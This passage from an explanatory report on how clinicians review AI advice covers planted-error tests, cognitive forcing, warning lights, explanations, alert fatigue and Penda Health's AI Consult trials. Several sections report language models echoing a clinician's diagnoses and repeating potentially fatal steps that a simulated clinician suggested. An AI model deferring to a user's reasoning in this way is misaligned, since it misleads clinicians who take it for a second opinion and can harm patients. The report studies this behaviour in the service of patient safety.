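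5. **Go through the wrong advice with everyone afterward.** Otherwise somebody may take it back to the ward.

Staff should know that they are taking part in a test, that some advice may be wrong and that managers won't use the results against them. They shouldn't know how many errors there are.

Scoring needs the most care because the two rates were designed for advice with a single answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly right, and that people may accept one part and reject another. If a doctor accepts the right antibiotic and corrects its dose, a single mark for the whole plan would hide the correction. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring how much people change the text, but this is less useful here because edits were a poor sign of careful review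 in the simulated inbox. A chatbot's influence builds up over several exchanges, so the hospital should save the whole conversation and score the final plan.

The test needs a higher share of wrong advice than clinicians see in practice, because a decision counts toward resistance only if the advice is wrong and the clinician was right at first. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but only 48 counted. If 12 clinicians each see six wrong outputs, they make 72 decisions on wrong advice, and about 47 will count if the clinicians are right at first in 65% of them. A result based on that many decisions is still imprecise, and the study's interval ran from 51% to 78%. A clinic with four doctors using the same six outputs would get about 16 decisions that count. If the doctors kept their right answer in eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. A test of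 that size could reveal a serious problem but would be too imprecise to compare two products.

The hospital should report both rates with their counts, the cases where clinician and model were both wrong, and the score of the model alone on the same cases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly separates changes that corrected a physician's diagnosis from those that misled the physician. Nobody should rank individual clinicians on these figures, because each clinician sees only six pieces of wrong advice.

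The average score from such a test is misleading until the hospital adjusts it to the product's real error rate. Suppose clinicians end with the right plan in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. If 3% of the live product's advice is wrong, then:

expected accuracy = (0.97 × 95%) + (0.03 × 50%) = 93.7%

The product alone would be right 97% of the time. The 95% is probably too low for ordinary work because the hospital chose difficult cases. The hospital should repeat the calculation with a sample of routine cases. It should also count dangerous errors separately, since catching those may matter more than the total.

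Writing down a plan first probably reduces anchoring, so clinicians may be harder to mislead in this test than in practice. A hospital with enough staff can give the same 24 cases to a second, randomly chosen group who see the advice from the start. This group can't provide adoption or resistance rates, but if its members end with many more wrong plans on the six bad cases, the two-step test overstates how well the review will work.

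## Designing the screen and the order of work

A hospital can set the software to hide its advice until the clinician has entered a view, so that writing down a first decision becomes part of everyday work. The software can also show a warning beside the advice, explain the advice, or withhold it when it is probably wrong. Researchers have tested all of these methods with clinicians working through prepared cases, and each takes extra time or introduces errors of its own.

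### Who goes first

Doctors who write down their own assessment before seeing the model's draft reply should be less likely to anchor on it, because they can compare the draft with their own note, such as "dehydration, needs to be seen today." Researchers call steps that make people think before they can accept advice "cognitive forcing." *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI.

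*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best clinical test of whether physicians should see a model's advice before or after giving their own answers. The trial gave 70 US physicians, nearly all internists, up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The advice-first group saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The answer-first group worked with ordinary references, gave the model the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The system also produced a table comparing the physician's reasoning with the model's, which showed whether the physician or the model had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. The answer-first group saw this table straight away, while the advice-first group could ask for it.

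Physicians scored 75% before seeing any advice. The answer-first group reached 82% after revising, the advice-first group scored 85%, and the model alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

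This result counts against making doctors answer first, but the advice in the trial was mostly good and the researchers planted no errors in it. Xu and colleagues found that seeing a suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. Both findings may well be true. Suppose seeing the advice first raises accuracy by 3 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. Showing advice first would then produce more right answers as long as fewer than one in six pieces of advice were wrong. A clinic whose model is wrong 3% of the time would lose some average accuracy by making doctors answer first. It might still require this for blood thinners, where following one wrong recommendation could be fatal.

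Having the physician answer first also affected the model's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of answer-first cases and 3% of advice-first cases, although the model had been instructed to do its own analysis. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When a simulated clinician's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning hardly changed. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure reversed most or all of the drop in the three models they tried it on.

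A more reliable fix is probably to withhold the clinician's assessment from the model until the model has finished its own analysis. The software can run the model when the clinician opens the chart, hide the result until the clinician has entered an assessment, and then compare the two.

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors stay more independent if they answer before seeing the AI's advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a trial in which radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less and found it less helpful. In the endocrinology study *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, however, five specialists who diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed the AI's answers gave final diagnoses closer to the AI's than three who used it from the start. The two groups were similarly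 accurate. But the study did not randomly assign these eight doctors, and those who returned to a finished case just to see the AI's answer may have treated it as a correction.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 seconds when they saw the advice first. The 57-second difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, answering first would add 38 minutes a day for a doctor who reviews 40 pieces of advice. A shorter step might be enough for patient messages. The doctor could mark each message as urgent, not urgent or unsure before the draft appears. At 10 seconds each, marking 40 messages would take under seven minutes a day. The doctor would then have to read the mother's account of her vomiting child before reading the reassuring draft. This compromise is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it.

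A forced step can also become a formality when time is short, because a doctor with a full inbox may type anything that unlocks the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of decisions, the experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. A time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger.

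Cognitive forcing has failed in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing can also make people follow correct advice less often, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. Users often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results from teaching clinicians to pause without a prompt from the screen. A hospital should therefore save the forced first answer for advice that could do serious harm if wrong.

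### A warning beside the advice

Review would take less effort if the software could flag doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested this approach with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. Their average reasoning score was 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

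According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

The result is encouraging, because in the same team's earlier trial, 20 hours of training did not make physicians reliable reviewers. However, the physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The main score also combines sound and flawed advice, so some of the gain may have come from physicians making better use of the sound advice.

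The light may have looked better in the study than it would in practice, because GPT-5.1 was checking errors that the researchers had planted in the advice. In ordinary use it would be checking its own errors, and a model that has just recommended the wrong drug may well be confident in that drug.

Adding models from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option substantially more often than the third of the time expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below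 the best single model's 90.5%. Medicine may differ from law, and a model can sometimes spot an error it would also have made. But in the brain bleed case, every checking model that read the same chart without the scanned letter would have approved the blood thinner.

Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 pieces of advice, and the light turns red for 80% of the errors that the checking models don't also make and for none of the errors that they do. Suppose too that clinicians catch 60% of the errors with a red light but only 20% of the rest, because the missing warning reassures them. Without any light they would catch 33%, as the doctors in the simulated inbox did.

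| Errors that the checking models share | Errors with a red light | Errors that clinicians catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 | 52% |
| Half | 12 of 30 | 36% |
| 80% | About 5 of 30 | 26% |

In this example, the light does more harm than good once the checking models share more than about 60% of the product's errors. A hospital can measure its own share by running the checking models on wrong answers the product gave in local testing. It should also measure how often correct advice gets a red light (the next section covers when a warning should interrupt). Marking only doubtful advice, with no green light, might reduce false reassurance, but this is untested.

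Checks that work differently from the model are much less likely to share its errors. For example, a fixed rule can compare the dose with the latest kidney test, and a pharmacist can phone the patient.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A warning is a signal to look harder, and an explanation may show the clinician where to look. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, using a short description and at least one scan per case.

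| What the radiologists saw | Average length | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis | 189 words | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists judging the advice better when they could follow the reasoning. That is true compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. The clearer difference was in correct diagnoses, which they followed 91–94% of the time with the reasoning and 81–90% of the time without it.

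Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its advice, which was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the ranked list. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though it still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for correctness. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence for having a model reason before it answers, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. The 30% figure comes from only four wrong cases.

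The ranked list did worst, even though doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. A better model than GPT-4 would have put the right diagnosis first more often, but a long list is not a safeguard by itself.

An explanation helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. A doctor can check "Her kidney function is 38 and the guideline's limit is 45" against the record in a few seconds. "This is a well-established first-line treatment with an excellent safety profile" gives the doctor nothing to look up, and it may be true of the drug but irrelevant to a patient whose kidneys are failing. The first explanation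 is also useful regardless of how the model reached its answer.

Readers who can't check an explanation can only judge how convincing it sounds. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Experienced doctors may be less vulnerable, as in the skin disease study, but long explanations still take them time to read. At 240 words a minute, the step-by-step reasoning took about half a minute longer to read than the diagnosis alone, or 21 minutes over 40 cases.

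### Withholding advice

If wrong advice does more harm than no advice, the software could show nothing when the model is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each saw nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

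The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the predictions from an AI model (not a language model). The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The results below cover only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Left a condition untreated |
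|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 when they worked without AI. They did this even though they had confirmed at the start that the message did not convey an opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the remaining predictions may draw attention away from the missing one. If the screen shows that pneumonia is likely and gives no prediction for heart failure, a doctor may treat only the pneumonia.

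The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change from that baseline. The miss rate rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, and by 13 points among those who hadn't. That is a reason to explain the message well during training, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, which may account for some of the difference.

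The experiment made withholding look easier than it is, because the researchers already knew each patient's diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real product doesn't have the correct diagnoses in advance. One substitute is to run the model many times and show only the advice that it gives consistently. Lopez and colleagues tried this with 20 runs per case, keeping next steps that appeared in more than half. After a simulated clinician had suggested harmful steps, the models repeated an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones without the filter and 5.3% with it. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps. Even with the filter, GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps, because a consistency filter can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time.

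Omissions by a language model are also harder to notice. Its treatment plan may leave out heart failure without any message to show the gap. The screen could list each problem that the software did not assess and let the clinician choose "treat", "don't treat" or "test further". This should make omissions harder to overlook, but it needs testing, and the clinician would have to assess those problems unaided.

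### One recommendation on two screens

An invented 74-year-old woman has a bladder infection. Her kidney function, measured as eGFR (higher is better), was 62 in March and 38 last week. Her clinic's guideline says to avoid nitrofurantoin below 45. The model has used the March result and recommends the drug. A badly designed screen might look like this:

> **Recommended: nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for 5 days**
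>
> An effective first-line choice for uncomplicated bladder infection. Kidney function is adequate. Confidence: 94%. Sources: 3.
>
> **Accept and order** | More options

The only statement about her kidneys is wrong, and the result that disproves it is on another screen. "More options" opens a form for the doctor to justify a different choice. Published designs also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. In *SimClinician* (2025), a testbed for AI in mental health diagnosis, accepting the AI's recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires an extra confirmation. Its designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes, but the confirmation also discourages justified ones.

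A better screen can display the same wrong recommendation in a way that exposes the mistake.

| Part of the screen | What the doctor sees | Support for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own choice | A box for a drug or "unsure", which the doctor fills in before the advice appears | Mixed results in experiments |
| Advice | Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for 5 days | |
| Patient facts | eGFR **38** on November 28 (62 on March 4). Takes spironolactone. | Indirect, from experiments on easier checking |
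| Source passage | "Avoid nitrofurantoin if eGFR is below **45**." | Some, mostly from outside medicine |
| Missing data | Urine culture pending. One scanned hospital letter not read. | Only plausible |
| Alternatives | Fosfomycin, single dose: suitable at this eGFR. Trimethoprim: risk of high potassium with spironolactone. | Only plausible, and a long ranked list did badly |
| Buttons | Order, change or reject, with one click each | Only plausible |

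The patient facts should come directly from the laboratory system and drug list, so that the doctor can compare 38 with 45 without trusting anything the model wrote. If the model supplied the facts, it could repeat the March result here. A fixed rule could also catch this error, and the clinic should have one. The layout is more useful for problems that no rule covers, such as a warning in the unread letter.

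The screen shows the source passage in full because a link is easy to ignore. In an experiment cited by *Show me the evidence* (2026), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But in the dermatology study, a passage on the right topic could make a wrong answer more persuasive, so the passage has to address the decision itself. *Show me the evidence* also describes a design that gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. The better screen partly follows this design by including a reason against trimethoprim in its alternatives.

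The better screen puts everything on one page and has no confidence percentage. Rahdari and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians, who disliked probabilities and nested screens and examined the model's reasoning more critically in a visual layout than in a chat. These findings are useful for design but don't show that clinicians would catch more errors with this screen.

This screen might take 20 seconds to read, compared with three for the bad one. To find out whether the extra time is worthwhile, a hospital can randomly assign clinicians to one of the two layouts and give everyone the same cases, including some with advice known to be wrong. With 12 clinicians per layout and six wrong outputs per clinician, the test would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch. Hospitals that use the same product would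 do better to run the test together.

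## Setting when the system interrupts

A good screen helps only if the clinician looks at it. Software can wait until the clinician opens the advice, put a small mark beside an order, or interrupt the clinician's work with a pop-up. If it waits, clinicians won't see advice about problems they haven't noticed. But clinicians who get too many pop-ups learn to close them without reading them. Hospitals have more than 20 years of evidence on pop-ups, mostly from drug alerts.

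### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when clinicians order drugs. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. In the oldest data, from late 2000, they overrode about 91%.

Clinicians still override most alerts about drugs that are dangerous together. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of these alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the figure at 90% across 16 studies.

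Staff also override most other pop-ups. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different pop-ups in Mayo Clinic hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding those about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven of the 1,500 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

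Clinicians usually spend very little time on each pop-up. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an academic health system where 53,106 inpatient pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. That is enough time to close the pop-up but not to look up a kidney test.

Some of these overrides harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more such events. In one of these studies, from July 2016 to April 2017, intensive care staff overrode 88.5% of the alerts about matters such as allergies, drug interactions and kidney function.

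The overall benefit of the alerts to patients is less clear. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the benefit as unproven.

### Why a high override rate doesn't identify the problem

A high override rate could mean careless clinicians or poor alerts, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Poly and colleagues include Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, in which reviewers used patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate.

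| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the allergy overrides were usually right and the kidney overrides were usually wrong. A hospital that tracked only override rates would treat the two alerts alike. The allergy alert should probably be more selective, for example by not appearing when the patient has already taken the drug safely. The kidney alert needs a better response, perhaps from a pharmacist.

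Other studies have found the same two extremes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs risky for patients with poor kidney function. According to Poly and colleagues, only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate.

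Users sometimes override an alert because they aren't ready to act on it yet. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often because they wanted to measure the blood pressure again first. Rechecking first is good practice, but the software counts it as an override.

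An alert may also reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. At Mayo Clinic, staff overrode 99% of pop-ups warning that nobody had verified a patient's home medications. Doctors saw this warning if they opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished. Another pop-up prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because depression was on the patient's list of past problems, even if the depression was unrelated to the admission. Four of the eight pop-ups with consistently high numbers of overrides existed to meet regulatory requirements, which makes them harder to remove.

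Judging overrides is also less objective than the percentages make it seem. Reviewers in Nanji's study accepted only 12% of drug interaction overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary care in the same years, reviewers accepted 68.2%, even though the researchers had picked the 62 clinicians who overrode such alerts most often. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, so the gap probably comes from differences in the alerts and the criteria. A hospital should therefore write down its criteria before it grades any overrides and keep them the same.

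### Too many alerts and too many repeats

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Too many alerts might overload clinicians, or clinicians might gradually stop noticing an alert they see repeatedly. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about 19% of them. The typical clinician also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

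The results favored overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time.

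The study compared different clinicians, so it can't prove that cutting reminders would make any one of them more attentive. Those who received more reminders may have had patients with more urgent problems, although the researchers adjusted for other illnesses. The study also counted a reminder as not accepted if the doctor gave the vaccine without clicking on it. Still, removing repeated reminders takes little effort, and a hospital can easily test whether it helps.

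To know whether clinicians are becoming fatigued by an alert, a hospital needs figures on how they responded to it in its first weeks. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether poor responses come from fatigue or from an alert that was poor from the start. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. It recommends looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

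### How AI Consult interrupts a visit

Traditional alerts cover only problems that somebody has written a rule for. AI Consult, used in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, has a language model check the whole visit for problems. The model reviews the clinician's work, reversing the usual roles, and the clinician then judges its objections. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

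The first version ran only when the clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% during that period. It also warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help. According to Korom and colleagues, the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically.

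1. The clinician types in the patient's record as usual. When they leave the field for the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the record so far to the model in the background.
2. The model follows written instructions that include clinical guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and sample answers. It returns a color, a reason for the color and an action to consider.
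3. Green produces a check mark. Yellow produces a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is. If they change it, the model checks it again and may return a different color.

The model returned an average of about 7.5 answers per visit in the 2025 study described below, so a pop-up for each one would have made the tool unusable.

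Penda tried several trigger points. In an early design, the model ran only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, so changing it was awkward. Alerts can also come too early. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Running the check as the clinician leaves a field gives feedback while the decision is fresh and still easy to change.

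Penda had to work through several timing problems. In testing, closing a red pop-up triggered a check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which often produced another red pop-up. Clinicians also paused after each entry in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green check mark. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers came too slowly, so Penda rewrote the software to return them in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the drugs, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

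AI Consult has no numerical score to adjust, so Penda sets its thresholds by defining the colors and giving examples in the prompt, the model's written instructions. Penda added examples to make sure missing vital signs produced a red alert, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing details in the patient's history also produced many red alerts at first. These details were often worth having, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the standard.

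Independent physicians later rated a sample of visits without seeing the colors. Their ratings show how well the thresholds separated good decisions from bad ones.

| Color of the model's last answer | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colors put the visits in the right order, but a third of the treatments with a green check mark still contained an error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color. Green therefore means only that the clinician can carry on, but they could easily think it means the plan is right. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

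### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report testing AI Consult in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, though the two groups they describe add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently, which Penda calls shadow mode. A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

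In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, which is a worthwhile improvement but still a high rate. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes versus 13.0.

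OpenAI makes the model behind AI Consult. It funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit the effect of this conflict of interest, but the results needed independent confirmation.

The study also shows that a compulsory click achieves little by itself. Penda tracked visits "left in red", where the model's last answer about at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, this happened in 35–40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then fixed the display problems and began encouraging use. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those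 without it.

The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterward. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active support. That is plausible, but the technical repairs happened around the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Clinicians also started to get fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first answer about any part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Some may instead have learned how to write notes that avoid red alerts. For example, a clinician who types a normal breathing rate for a child without counting avoids the alert without improving care.

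Publishing each clinician's left-in-red rate has a similar drawback because it rewards agreement with the model. A clinician who rightly refuses a red alert looks worse than one who gives in. A hospital that uses this rate for coaching should first exclude the refusals that reviewers judge correct.

An infant's death during the first month shows why the display needs testing before launch. The infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them. The software didn't yet display red alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

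### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested the same version of AI Consult in a more independent trial between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and analyzed results for 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

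The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a figure below 1 favors AI Consult. The raw rate was higher with AI Consult but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

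The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, an ambitious target. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better anyway, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. That would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

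The written records improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the screen let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note may reflect the model's reasoning more than the clinician's. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly.

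### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 (91.8%). It also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified. The counts in the trial's flow diagram are related as follows.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
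| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

Clinicians followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, so the 71.6% doesn't measure how often they ignored good advice. If a red alert recommended a test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, a clinician who did the two most important things would still count as partly following the advice. Unjustified outright refusals made up 21.4% of the 1,000 cases.

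The panel may also have been too strict, because clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down, such as knowing that the pharmacy had run out of a drug or that the patient couldn't pay for a test. But the panel approved only 18 of the 232 outright refusals (about 8%), and unrecorded reasons probably don't explain all the rest.

These clinicians had the authority to refuse any advice and often used it. But real review also requires them to choose the right advice to refuse, and the evidence that they did is poor. The panel considered 42 of the 1,000 outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Assuming it counted every refusal of such an output as justified, clinicians refused at most 18 of the 42 outright, though they may have left out the dangerous parts of some others.

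An earlier evaluation by Agweyu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the tool's first version. Of 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 other visits, but in 62% of all visits the clinician changed nothing after reading the advice. The two evaluations used different versions of the tool and different graders, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that clinicians in this network both rejected a lot of good advice and accepted a lot of bad advice.

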